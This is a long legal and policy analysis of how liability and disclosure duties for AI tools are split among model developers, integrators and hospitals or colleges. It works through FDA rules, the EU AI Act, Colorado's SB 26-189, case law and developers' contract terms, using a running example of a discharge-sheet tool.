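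Device makers have mostly asked the FDA to use the powers and systems it already has. In the monitoring consultation, the Medical Device Manufacturers Association suggested that a *locked* model, which does not change by itself over time, might need no monitoring after sale. That rule is risky for a device built on another company's model, because the developer may replace the model while the integrator still regards its product as locked. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that AdvaMed, another device industry group, argued after the 2024 advisory meeting that the FDA's existing tools were sufficient, and that the American College of Radiology disagreed.

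The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) drew on views from device manufacturers, foundation model providers and health systems. The Chamber supports using the two axes to guide decisions about risk and evidence, but does not want them to become a new classification system. It fears that small differences in how a maker describes a device could lead to very different burdens, so companies would design around the boundaries. It thinks the FDA should first decide whether a function is a device at all, and should not presume that software for patients is riskier. It also wants tests of specific clinical tasks, because a general finding of "competency" might suggest abilities that a system doesn't have.

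The Chamber is right that the boundary between informing and directing needs worked examples. But its letter is a poor guide to what model developers alone would accept. Developers, device makers and hospitals have opposing interests in who must disclose and who must monitor, so a federation that represents all of them has good reason to concentrate on the burdens they share. An earlier letter from CTA, the consumer technology industry's trade association, was similarly general. CTA asked the FDA to look first to existing oversight and to avoid overly restrictive rules, but accepted that device rules would need adapting to generative AI.

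### Two rules that stop before the developer

Two other federal rules, both from HHS, apply to AI in hospitals even when the AI is not a medical device. Each rule binds a different party.

The transparency rule, HTI-1, dates from 2024 and applies to companies that sell certified health records software. Certification is voluntary, but Medicare pays hospitals less if they don't use certified software, so nearly every large records vendor seeks it. Since January 2025, a vendor that supplies a predictive tool with its software has had to let users see 31 facts about the tool, including its purpose, the uses its makers caution against, the data used to develop it, its test results, and how often it is updated and rechecked. The rule's definition of a predictive tool covers language models that support clinical decisions. Clinicians could look up this information if the hospital's records vendor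 supplied the discharge tool, but if the hospital bought the tool separately from an integrator, HTI-1 would generally not require anyone to provide the information.

HTI-1 does not bind the model developer either. A vendor can pass on only what the developer tells it, and the vendor may mark some facts as unavailable. In December 2025 HHS proposed a deregulatory rule, HTI-5, that would remove these "model card" disclosures from certification. If HHS finalizes the rule in that form, hospitals would have to get the same facts by contract.

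The second rule implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. Under the 2024 version, a hospital must make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. This requirement has applied since May 2025. In its earlier proposal, quoted by AAPM, a society of medical physicists, HHS explained that providers would not be liable for algorithms they did not develop but could be liable for decisions that relied on them.

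Jesse Ehrenfeld, then president of the American Medical Association, said in May 2024 that if an algorithm led to discrimination, "you, solely the clinician, are liable now", Law360 reported. He overstated clinicians' liability, because the rule applies to organisations such as hospitals and insurers as well as to doctors' practices. But he was right that the company behind the algorithm usually has no duty under the rule.

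In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the rule's protections for gender identity. The duty to check decision tools still covers the other grounds, though HHS could narrow it through a new rule. The duty is hard to apply to a language model because the model may read a whole chart, including the patient's age, sex and race. In the discharge example, the duty would matter if, for instance, the tool omitted warnings more often from sheets written in Spanish. It would not matter if the omissions affected every patient equally, because that would not be discrimination.

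The HTI-1 disclosures and the Section 1557 duty work better together. HHS has said that, in judging whether a hospital made reasonable efforts, it may consider what the hospital knew from the developer about a tool's potential to discriminate. HTI-1 gives hospitals some of that information, including whether a tool uses race or age as an input. If HHS removes the disclosures but keeps the duty, hospitals will have to look for discrimination with less information from developers.

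## What do laws written for AI require of developers and deployers?

American health rules do not apply to a company that only trains a general-purpose model. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts duties directly on such a company and different duties on the integrator and the hospital. That same year, Colorado passed a simpler law that placed one duty of reasonable care on both the company that makes an AI system and the institution that uses it, but the state replaced the law before the duty took effect.

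### Roles under the EU AI Act

In the discharge example, the integrator is the *provider* of an AI system, because it sells the tool under its own name. The hospital is the *deployer*, and the developer is the provider of a general-purpose AI model. One company can hold two of these roles, as OpenAI does when it sells a hospital a version of ChatGPT built on its own model.

The heaviest duties concern *high-risk* systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU safety law already requires an outside body to check, as many medical devices are. It can also be high-risk because it has a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, such as ranking job applicants, deciding university admissions, scoring credit or sorting patients in emergency care. The provider of a high-risk system must reduce its risks, control the quality of its data, write instructions,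 make human oversight possible and show that the system is accurate. Before selling it, the provider must also complete a *conformity assessment*, a formal check against these requirements.

Annex III does not mention discharge sheets, so the tool would be high-risk only if it were a medical device that needed an outside check. The integrator could argue, much as it could in America, that its tool only does paperwork. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) address this kind of question but leave the duties of providers and deployers to later guidelines.

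Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason was that the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, only in October 2026. The Act largely exempts systems already on sale before the new dates, unless their design later changes significantly.

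Model developers got no such delay. Their duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. So in December 2026 the developer in the example already has enforceable duties under the Act, while the integrator and the hospital have very few.

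### What the developer must hand over

Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, a developer must prepare two sets of documents. One explains how it trained and tested the model, and regulators can ask to see it. The other must give companies that want to build on the model a good understanding of what it can and cannot do, and enough information to meet their own duties. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XII*, the second set must include at least a general description of the model and details such as its acceptable uses, its licence and the data used to train it.

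Article 53 requires the developer to keep these documents up to date, so it would have to revise them after the update in the discharge example. But it only has to make them available. An integrator that did not check them again would not learn of the change from them, and one that did check might read only that the model's answers had become shorter. Developers of open-source models need not prepare either set, unless the model is powerful enough for the Act to class it as having *systemic risk*.

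The Act does not specify when tuning a model on hospital documents would make an integrator a model developer itself. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that the Commission has since issued guidelines that set a threshold based on computing power. A company becomes the provider of a new model if its modification uses more than about a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, that is more than 3 × 10^24, far more than anyone would use to tune a discharge tool. Even above the threshold, the company's duties cover only its own modification, according to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*.

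For high-risk systems, the fourth paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 25* also requires the integrator and any company that supplies part of the system to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the integrator needs to comply. The July 2026 amendment added AI models to the list of supplied parts, so the paragraph now clearly applies to the developer.

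This is the integrator's best chance to ask for notice before an update, and for time on the old version while it tests the new one. But the Act leaves the terms to the parties, and a developer may offer a small integrator only its standard terms. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model developers, may publish voluntary template terms.

Suppliers of free open-source tools need not sign such an agreement, but this exemption does not cover general-purpose models. Oddly, the developer of an open model may therefore be exempt from documentation under Article 53 but still need a written agreement under Article 25. Such an agreement is hard to arrange with thousands of companies that downloaded the model without asking.

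### What the hospital must do

If the discharge tool were high-risk, the hospital would have to follow the integrator's instructions for use and assign oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training and authority. The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires a deployer to feed in only relevant data and to keep the system's logs for at least six months. If the hospital had reason to think the tool was dangerous even when used as instructed, it would have to stop using it and tell both the integrator and the authorities. After a serious incident, it would have to tell the integrator immediately, before anyone else.

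American device law also requires hospitals to report deaths to manufacturers, but Article 26 applies before anyone is hurt. A pharmacist who noticed several missing warnings could prompt a report to the one company able to test the tool for all its customers.

The hospital's duty to monitor is limited because it must monitor "on the basis of the instructions for use". If the integrator's instructions do not tell customers to run a fixed set of test cases every week, a hospital that never runs any may still have complied. Training does not guarantee safe use either, as the trial with AI-trained doctors in Pakistan showed.

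Under a separate provision, banks automatically satisfy the duty to monitor if they follow the governance rules in financial services law. This makes more sense where those rules already require someone to check models.

Some deployers must also assess a system's effects on people's fundamental rights before using it. These are mainly public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission has published a draft template for the assessment and is taking comments until 15 January 2027. The duty starts on 2 December 2027.

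Regulators can fine a provider or deployer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking these rules, with lower limits for small firms. The Act does not give injured patients compensation, but a breach of its safety rules can help a patient show that a product was defective under the Product Liability Directive.

### When an institution becomes a provider

Under Article 25, a deployer can become the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties, in three situations. A hospital becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, although a contract can leave the duties with the original provider. It also becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system, or if it gives a system that is not high-risk a high-risk purpose, for example by telling its emergency staff to rank arriving patients with a general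 office chatbot.

The rule is sensible because the hospital made the decision that created the risk. But the hospital has to assess the conformity of a product that it did not build and cannot look inside. The original provider stops being responsible for that system but must help the new provider. Until July 2026 the Act described this help only in general terms. The amendment now says that, where relevant, the help includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing.

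None of this applies if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, so a company can avoid the duty with a sentence in its terms. It is unclear whether that sentence also frees the company from the written agreement in the fourth paragraph, because that paragraph contains no such exception. Schnurr (2026) raised the question in June in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, and the July amendment did not resolve it.

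### Systems that keep changing

Schnurr's paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators and companies, examines what happens when a system changes after passing its conformity assessment. Software built on a language model may change every few weeks. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series the paper belongs to.

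A *substantial modification* is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's purpose. Only such a change makes the system count as new and require a new assessment.

Schnurr uses the example of a retailer that screens applicants for entry-level jobs with AI to show how hard it is to draw that line. If the retailer also starts judging current employees for promotion, feeds in their attendance records and adds analysis of video interviews, it has probably made a substantial modification. This is much less clear if it only extends the tool to all its job openings, retrains it on the past year's applications, or lowers the cut-off score in the settings menu. In another variant, the vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version, which significantly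 changes the tool's accuracy. This is very close to the update in the discharge example, and whether it is a substantial modification depends on whether the original assessment anticipated such a change.

Providers therefore have a reason to describe future changes as broadly as they can in that first assessment. There should be a limit, because the FDA's change control plans have already shown that it is hard to predict another company's updates, and approval of "any later version of the model" would cover changes that nobody had evaluated.

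Schnurr gives a more worrying example, in which a hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors. The first estimates each patient's risk before surgery. The second advises on anaesthetic doses and the third watches for deterioration on the ward, and both adjust to that estimate. The fourth uses the ward system's output to help manage beds and discharges. The first vendor then releases a planned update that makes its estimates more accurate for elderly patients. Because the estimates now mean something slightly different, the ward system may start raising alarms too late, although nobody has changed it. No vendor has made a substantial modification, so nobody has to reassess anything. Only the hospital can see all four systems, and Article 26 does not clearly require it to test them together.

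A deployer becomes a provider by changing a system's purpose, which assumes that somebody decided to change it. But an AI agent working across an organisation's systems may start doing a high-risk task, such as comparing job candidates, without anyone telling it to.

The paper recommends lists of changes that do and do not count as substantial, like the existing ones for medical software in the EU. Schnurr wants most routine updates to stay outside the rule, because heavy duties would discourage companies from improving their systems. As a safeguard, he suggests regulators could require a periodic check on whether small updates have added up to a large one. That check looks well worth the effort in the discharge case, where testing the finished tool could replace most of the argument about how big the change was.

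Schnurr also finds that the Act largely leaves open who must tell whom about a change. It does not appear to require a company that modifies a system to inform the original provider, and he thinks the notification duties in both directions need clarifying. *Article 96* obliges the European Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 25 and 26 and on substantial modification. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, a Commission statement, lists separate documents on responsibilities along the value chain and on modification. Schnurr described them as forthcoming in June 2026, and they still seem to be in preparation. Until they appear, an integrator negotiating with a developer has little official guidance to cite.

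### Colorado's duty of reasonable care

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, passed in May 2024, was the first broad American state law on AI in important decisions. It covered systems that played a substantial part in decisions about jobs, schooling, loans, housing, insurance, health care, legal services and government services. Both developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of *algorithmic discrimination*, meaning unlawful differences in treatment or impact caused by AI. Courts would presume that a company had used reasonable care if it followed the act's detailed requirements, unless the state's attorney general proved otherwise.

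This comes closer than any other law in this field to a shared duty of care, but only the attorney general could enforce it, and it covered only discrimination. It would not have applied to a tool that dropped drug warnings for everyone equally. Businesses objected to the cost and to the vagueness of the duty, and the legislature postponed the start from February to June 2026. In April 2026 xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, sued to block the act, arguing that it violated free speech, and the US Justice Department joined the suit on xAI's side.

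The following month the legislature repealed the act and replaced it with Senate Bill 26-189. The new law drops the duty of reasonable care, the lawsuit's main target, and relies instead on notices and records.

| | 2024 act (never took effect) | SB 26-189 (from 1 January 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| General duty | Reasonable care against foreseeable discrimination, for both parties | None |
| Developer | Documentation; report of discovered discrimination to deployers and the attorney general within 90 days | Documentation; notice of material updates within a reasonable time |
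| Deployer | Risk management programme; yearly impact assessments; notices; appeal with human review | Notices; explanation within 30 days of an adverse outcome; correction of data; human review where commercially reasonable |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general, usually after 60 days to fix the problem |

### What SB 26-189 requires

Suppose an integrator uses a developer's general-purpose model to build a tool that ranks applicants, and a Colorado college buys it. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies if the ranking *materially influences* the admission decision, meaning it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. A tool that only summarises applications for a human reader, without scoring or recommending anyone, falls outside the act.

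The act treats the integrator as a developer because it sells a tool for this purpose. The integrator must tell the college what the tool is for, how people might misuse it, what kinds of data trained it (as far as the integrator knows), its known limitations, and how to monitor it and review its results. It must also give notice of any *material update*, which includes changes to model parameters and default settings that it knows or should know are likely to affect the tool's performance in its intended use. A public release note is enough only if the integrator tells each customer directly that it has published one.

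No other American law described so far contains a plainer duty to tell an institution that its AI has changed. But "within a reasonable time" does not clearly mean before the change, so the college could use the new version for half an admissions season before being told. The act also requires the integrator to keep version numbers, change logs and copies of its notices for three years, which would help an investigator work out what happened.

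The company that trained the model may have no duties under the act. A company that makes a component counts as a developer if it designed, marketed, documented or configured the component for such decisions. The act exempts a component maker if another company built its component into the tool without its *actual knowledge*. This resembles the component rule in product liability, and it is fair to a company that sells access to a general-purpose model. But a developer can easily avoid actual knowledge, which gives it a reason not to ask what its customers build. An integrator that isn't told about a model change also can't tell the college about it.

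The college must tell applicants that it uses the tool, and a prominent public notice is enough. If it rejects someone with the tool's help, it must explain the tool's role in plain language within 30 days and say how to find out more, including the tool's name, version and developer. The applicant can ask to correct wrong data and to have a person reconsider the decision. The act allows a college to satisfy much of this through its existing student records procedures under FERPA. Lenders can also rely on notices that federal credit law already requires, if those notices provide the same information.

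The definition of *meaningful human review* is unusually demanding. The reviewer must have the authority to override the decision, be trained, look at the primary evidence and not "default to the system output". The experiments with doctors suggest that the last condition is the hardest to meet. Reading the application before seeing the ranking might help, but the act doesn't require it. The act also limits the right to a review to what is commercially reasonable.

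Most of this does not apply to hospitals. The act exempts organisations covered by HIPAA, and business associates working for them, from its documentation and notice duties, except in employment decisions. A hospital must still give patients a general notice that it uses advanced technologies, and must explain any AI it uses to decide who qualifies for financial help. Medical devices under FDA oversight are also exempt. The discharge tool would probably fall outside the act anyway, because drafting a sheet does not decide a patient's access to care. But the exemption also removes the update notice requirement from health care, the sector where an unannounced update could do the most physical harm. The exemption is based on HIPAA, a privacy law that has no equivalent requirement.

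Enforcement may be limited everywhere. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 the office must generally give a company 60 days to fix a violation, if it can be fixed, before taking action. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the work in the first year, assuming it would take two-fifths of one employee's time.

### Dividing the blame for discrimination

The act also deals with lawsuits under Colorado's existing discrimination laws. If the college's tool unlawfully screened out older applicants, both the college and the integrator could be liable, and the court would divide responsibility by relative fault. The act adds no joint and several liability beyond what existing law allows, and it voids some contract terms that would undo the division.

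A developer is liable under this part of the act only if the institution used the system as the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. If the college had bought a tool for placing students in maths classes and used it to reject applicants, the integrator would not be liable under these provisions. This gives vendors a reason to write narrow documentation, but they cannot rely on that alone. The company could still be liable if a salesperson recommended the tool for admissions or an engineer configured it for that use.

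This part of the act still appears to apply to hospitals, because the HIPAA exemption does not mention it. But it covers only discrimination, so an injured patient would still have to rely on negligence and product liability law, which the act does not change.

### Mobley v. Workday

A court can also apply much older laws to a vendor. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's recruitment software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. He sued Workday, not the employers, in a federal court in California in 2023.

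American laws against discrimination in hiring mostly bind employers, but they define an employer to include its agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley v. Workday to proceed on that basis. She found that the plaintiff had plausibly alleged that employers delegated a traditional part of hiring to Workday, because its software recommended some applicants and rejected others. She contrasted this with a spreadsheet, which an employer might use to sort applicants without delegating any judgment to its maker. She thought that treating software differently from a human recruiter could gut the discrimination laws.

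In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim. Workday denies that its software discriminates and says that employers make the decisions. Neither ruling decided whether Workday is right.

The reasoning depends on what the institution has handed over. In the Alabama heart screening case, the software company escaped the negligence claim because its licence left medical decisions to the clinic. Workday could not make a similar argument at this stage, because Mobley alleged that the software itself had rejected people. A tool that drafts a discharge sheet for signature looks more like the spreadsheet, and an AI agent that sends the sheet by itself looks more like Workday's software. But the laws Mobley used concern discrimination in employment, and they do not make a vendor the hospital's legal agent for medical errors. They might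 also not cover the developer of a model inside the vendor's product, since the employer would not have delegated anything directly to that developer.

### Laws on the most capable models

Several new laws do bind model developers, but for a different purpose. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its fullest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not punish employees who raise serious safety concerns. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

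The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Its examples include help with making biological weapons and a model that escapes its developer's control. One patient's bleed falls far below the threshold, and a hundred bleeds at a hundred hospitals would not meet it either, because they would be separate incidents.

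SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new model of this class or a substantially modified version of one. The report must include the model's intended uses and any restrictions. An integrator who watches for these reports might learn of an update that way. But the law does not require the developer to notify its customers or test how the change affects their products, and it gives injured people no right to sue.

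New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the AI Act's extra duties for models with systemic risk follow much the same pattern. Uuk reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had recorded, how these affected the EU and what they had changed as a result. A developer that investigates its own incidents well may also find ordinary faults sooner, but these laws don't require it to tell a hospital that uses its model about them.

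### The draft SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, is the proposal in Congress that bears most directly on developers' liability. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, the draft would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would not override stronger state laws, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Its sponsors will almost certainly need to take it up in the next Congress.

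Liability to third parties could matter a great deal to a patient who is two contracts away from the developer, because a rule based on what the model did might avoid the obstacles that the component rule creates. It would be harder to decide whether leaving a sentence out of a draft is an "action", particularly when a clinician then signed the sheet. An agent that sent the wrong instructions to the patient would fit the term much better, so such a law would probably do more to settle the dispute between hospitals and developers over agents than over the tools that hospitals use now.

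## What risk can contracts and insurance shift between the parties?

Statutes leave AI companies and their customers to settle much of their relationship by private agreement. The EU's AI Act requires a written agreement for every high-risk system but lets the companies choose most of the agreement's terms. The discharge tool in the example depends on two contracts, one between the developer and the integrator and one between the integrator and the hospital. These contracts can determine which of the three ultimately bears a loss, but not what the patient may claim, because the patient signed neither.

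### What two developers' standard terms contain

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* apply to companies that build products on its Claude models. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such documents, dates them to June 2025. The OpenAI equivalent compared here is a services agreement from May 2025.

| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Customer must judge whether an output suits its use and whether a person should review it | Customer is solely responsible for evaluating accuracy |
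| Warranty | None that outputs are accurate or complete | Service will match its documentation; nothing on accuracy |
| Developer covers the customer's losses from | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
| Customer covers the developer's losses from | Claims related to the customer's inputs or to uses that break Anthropic's policies | Claims related to the customer's application or content, or to uses that break the agreement |
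| Most that either owes the other | Fees for the previous 12 months, except under indemnities | The same, with a further exception for gross negligence and wilful misconduct |
| Notice of changes | 30 days for new contract terms | An email if an update materially reduces functionality |

Neither contract caps the indemnities, but the two parties' indemnities cover different things. The developer protects its customer against claims that an output infringed copyright, but not against claims that an output injured someone. An integrator that pays $5,000 a month could recover at most $60,000 for a bad model update, however much it lost. Yet it might owe the developer an unlimited sum if a patient sued over the integrator's product.

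The difference between the two customer indemnities matters in the discharge example. OpenAI's May 2025 wording covers any claim related to the customer's application, which plainly includes a claim about a discharge tool. ConductAtlas records that OpenAI reworded this indemnity in May 2026, but still describes it as making customers liable for claims that arise from their use of the service. Anthropic's version is narrower, although a lawyer could argue that the claim relates to an "input", the integrator's instruction to be concise.

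In work published with Stanford's CodeX centre in March 2025, the contract analysis company TermScout found that 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability, 33% offered an indemnity for intellectual property claims, 17% promised that the product would match its documentation, and some 92% claimed broad rights to use customers' data. The two developers are more generous than most vendors on several points. Both offer the intellectual property indemnity, and neither trains its models on business customers' content, though OpenAI may do so if the customer agrees. A hospital that has read only the developer's terms may therefore expect its integrator's terms to be more generous than they are.

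### Health and other high-stakes uses

Developers also publish usage policies and incorporate them into their contracts. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers recommendations about an individual in eleven areas, including medicine, credit, hiring, school admissions and public benefits. A qualified person must "meaningfully review" such a recommendation before anyone relies on it, must have the authority to change it, and remains responsible for its accuracy. The individual must also be told that AI helped produce it. In 2025 Anthropic's high-risk requirements applied only to outputs that consumers see, not to dealings between businesses. The current policy, which ConductAtlas dates to 12 November 2026, applies them to anyone who uses the models for these purposes.

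It is hard to tell whether a discharge sheet falls under the policy. The policy excludes help in understanding advice that a qualified person has already given, and a doctor had already prescribed both the warfarin and the antibiotic. But the exclusion does not apply if the explanation adds a recommendation, and telling a patient to have an extra blood test might well count as one.

If the policy covers the sheet, a clinician who signs it without reading may not have reviewed it meaningfully, which could break the policy. Anthropic's commercial terms require the integrator to indemnify Anthropic for claims related to uses that break the policy, including uses by the integrator's own customers. The integrator could therefore owe an uncapped amount because a clinician didn't read the sheet, even though it had no way of knowing.

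OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit customers from building tools that give others tailored advice requiring a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. They also prohibit automating high-stakes actions without human review in areas such as medicine, education and credit. OpenAI can make exceptions for particular partners.

OpenAI does not intend its services to be used to diagnose or treat illness, according to its *Service terms* (2026). Clinicians who use ChatGPT for Healthcare must verify its information, use their own judgment rather than rely primarily on its output, and not use it to analyse medical images or diagnostic signals. These conditions closely resemble two of the four that keep decision support software outside American medical device law. They may be sensible advice to clinicians, but they also help OpenAI argue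 that it has not made a medical device. The FDA could weigh them against how OpenAI markets the product, which has "Healthcare" in its name.

An integrator that sends patient records to OpenAI also needs a healthcare addendum, which contains the business associate agreement that federal privacy law requires. Under a November 2024 version, the integrator had to test the service for accuracy in its own use, tell the hospital about limitations, and ensure that only licensed or otherwise qualified people used it for health work. OpenAI accepted no responsibility for any treatment a patient received, but it raised its liability cap to the greater of $1 million or three times the yearly fees, an improvement for a small integrator.

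Anthropic's agreement for health data has similar testing and staffing duties, according to Aptible, which sells hosting for health software. Aptible says the privacy law requires none of this, because it does not govern clinical accuracy, and concludes that the restrictions exist to protect Anthropic from claims resembling malpractice. That is probably a large part of the reason, and Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes developers' disclaimers about legal advice similarly. But a clause can protect both the developer and the patient. The testing duty would help patients if the integrator carried it out, and a ban on unreviewed medical actions would stop an agent from sending a faulty sheet by itself. Requiring human review helps less where clinicians are bad at noticing the error, as the experiments suggest they are with plausible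 text.

OpenAI's service terms make the customer responsible for an agent's actions and for supervising it as closely as the task requires. Hospitals and developers may still disagree about who should be responsible for agents, but a hospital that accepts these terms takes on much of that responsibility, at least as between itself and OpenAI.

### Update notices, audits and data

The warning went missing because of an unannounced update, and neither contract clearly requires the developer to announce such an update. Under its May 2025 agreement, OpenAI must email the customer about an update that "materially reduces the Services functionality". The customer then has five business days to decide whether to end the agreement on 30 days' notice. But a model that writes shorter answers has arguably lost no functionality. Anthropic's commercial terms don't promise notice of changes in a model's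 behavior.

Both companies have sold access to dated versions of their models, so a customer can pin a version until the company retires it. The integrator in the example evidently did not pin a version, or its developer did not offer one. A hospital could ask about version pinning before buying.

OpenAI's agreement also entitles a customer to one independent security audit report a year. The report would show whether outsiders could access the patient's chart, but not whether the model had become worse at drug warnings. Under the 2024 healthcare addendum, OpenAI accepted patient data through its API only if it did not keep the data for human review. This protects privacy, but it also means OpenAI's staff could not review the faulty drafts later.

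### Why the patient can ignore the contracts

A liability cap binds only the parties that agreed to it, so the patient can still sue the hospital, the integrator and the developer for the full loss. Under the *Restatement (Third)*, a seller's disclaimer does not defeat an otherwise valid product liability claim for personal injury from a new product. The EU's Product Liability Directive also prohibits companies from using contracts to limit their liability to an injured person.

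A hospital might instead ask patients to sign a release from liability. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), a patient had signed a form on admission to a charitable hospital that released it from liability for its employees' negligence. The California Supreme Court refused to enforce the release because people who need a hospital lack the power to bargain over its terms.

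Contracts often cannot remove a public duty either. PYMNTS's *Hospitals Can’t Outsource AI Accountability* (2026) quotes Alaap Shah, a health lawyer at Epstein Becker Green, who points out that older laws apply to AI even though they weren't written with it in mind. A hospital that breaks a discrimination or privacy rule may be able to recover its costs from a vendor, but the regulator will still pursue the hospital.

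What each defendant finally pays can nevertheless differ greatly from its share of the blame. In the earlier Californian award of $1 million, the hospital bore 50% of the blame, the integrator 30% and the developer 20%. Suppose the patient collects the whole $600,000 for medical bills and lost earnings from the hospital, and each defendant pays its own share of the $400,000 for pain and suffering. The hospital has then paid $300,000 more than its share, $180,000 of it on the integrator's behalf and $120,000 on the developer's.

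The hospital pays the integrator $120,000 a year, and their contract caps the integrator's liability at that amount, so the hospital recovers only $120,000 of the $180,000 the integrator would otherwise owe and loses the other $60,000. The hospital has no contract with the developer, so it can claim the developer's $120,000 in full. If the integrator has promised to cover the developer's losses from any claim about the integrator's application, it then reimburses the developer for that $120,000 and for the $80,000 the developer paid for pain and suffering.

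| Party | Share of blame | Final cost with the hospital's cap only | Final cost with the cap and a broad indemnity to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | $500,000 | $560,000 | $560,000 |
| Integrator | $300,000 | $240,000 | $440,000 |
| Developer | $200,000 | $200,000 | $0 |

In the last column, the company that made the unannounced change pays nothing, and the patient recovers the same amount throughout. The indemnity might not hold entirely, because Californian courts are reluctant to read a general indemnity as covering a party's own active negligence unless the wording is clear. The hospital could also do worse than the table shows, because both developers' terms limit the liability of their "licensors" as well as their own, and an integrator that copied this wording might extend its $120,000 cap to the developer.

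All this assumes that the integrator has $440,000. If it doesn't, the developer's indemnity is worth only what the integrator can pay.

### Colorado's limit on indemnities

Colorado's SB 26-189 will soon void any contract term that indemnifies a developer or deployer for liability from its own acts or omissions in breach of the state's discrimination laws. The ban also covers terms that have the same effect, so companies cannot avoid it by changing the wording.

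Suppose the college ranks applicants with an integrator's tool, and a court awards rejected older applicants $500,000 and finds the integrator 60% at fault. The act voids a promise by the college to cover all the integrator's losses, so the integrator must pay its own $300,000 share. Without the act, that promise would leave the college paying the whole $500,000.

Under an exception in the act, the college's promise to cover the integrator can stand if the college used the tool in a way the integrator never intended, marketed or configured it for, and the integrator met its documentation duties. Cozen O'Connor's *Colorado Replaces Its AI Act with a Narrower Transparency-Focused Law* (2026) therefore advises developers to state their intended uses clearly.

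Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) predicts that the ban will lead both sides to test their systems, even though the legislature removed the earlier act's risk management requirements. The reasoning is sound, because a company that cannot pass its share of the loss to a customer has more reason to reduce it. But the act expressly lets companies insure against the same liability, so the ban's effect on testing depends largely on whether insurers charge more to companies that do not test.

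The act leaves other commercial terms enforceable, so a court would have to decide whether an ordinary liability cap has the effect of a forbidden indemnity. It is also unclear whether the ban applies to the contract between the integrator and the company that trained the model, which may be for general computing services rather than admissions decisions. The ban concerns only discrimination, so it would not change any figure in the warfarin table.

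### What a large buyer can refuse

Only some customers can negotiate a developer's standard terms. Anthropic can change its commercial terms by posting a new version, which takes effect 30 days later. But OpenAI agreed, in terms for US government buyers that the reseller Carahsoft has published, that material updates to its policies would not bind a customer that had not accepted them. Anthropic's usage policy also allows the company to adapt its restrictions in contracts with certain government customers to fit their public mission.

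A school usually accepts standard terms instead of negotiating a contract. Anthropic's terms for schools take effect when somebody with authority accepts them electronically or first uses the service. If a school has negotiated a separate written agreement, that agreement governs its teachers instead. A large district might negotiate one, but a rural school with no lawyer almost certainly won't.

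The reason is largely the cost of negotiating. If special terms take a developer's lawyers 20 hours at $500 an hour, they cost $10,000. That is trivial on a contract worth $5 million a year but would consume most of the profit on one worth $15,000. The small customer also cannot credibly threaten to leave, since other developers are likely to offer it much the same terms.

Small institutions must also keep up with changes to contract terms, which a large hospital can pay someone to monitor. OpenAI's *HIPAA Implementation and Configuration Guide* (2026), which forms part of the healthcare addendum, reserves OpenAI's right to revise it. BastionGPT, which sells its own health chatbot, warns that Anthropic's health terms can also change without the customer's signature and don't require Anthropic to flag the change.

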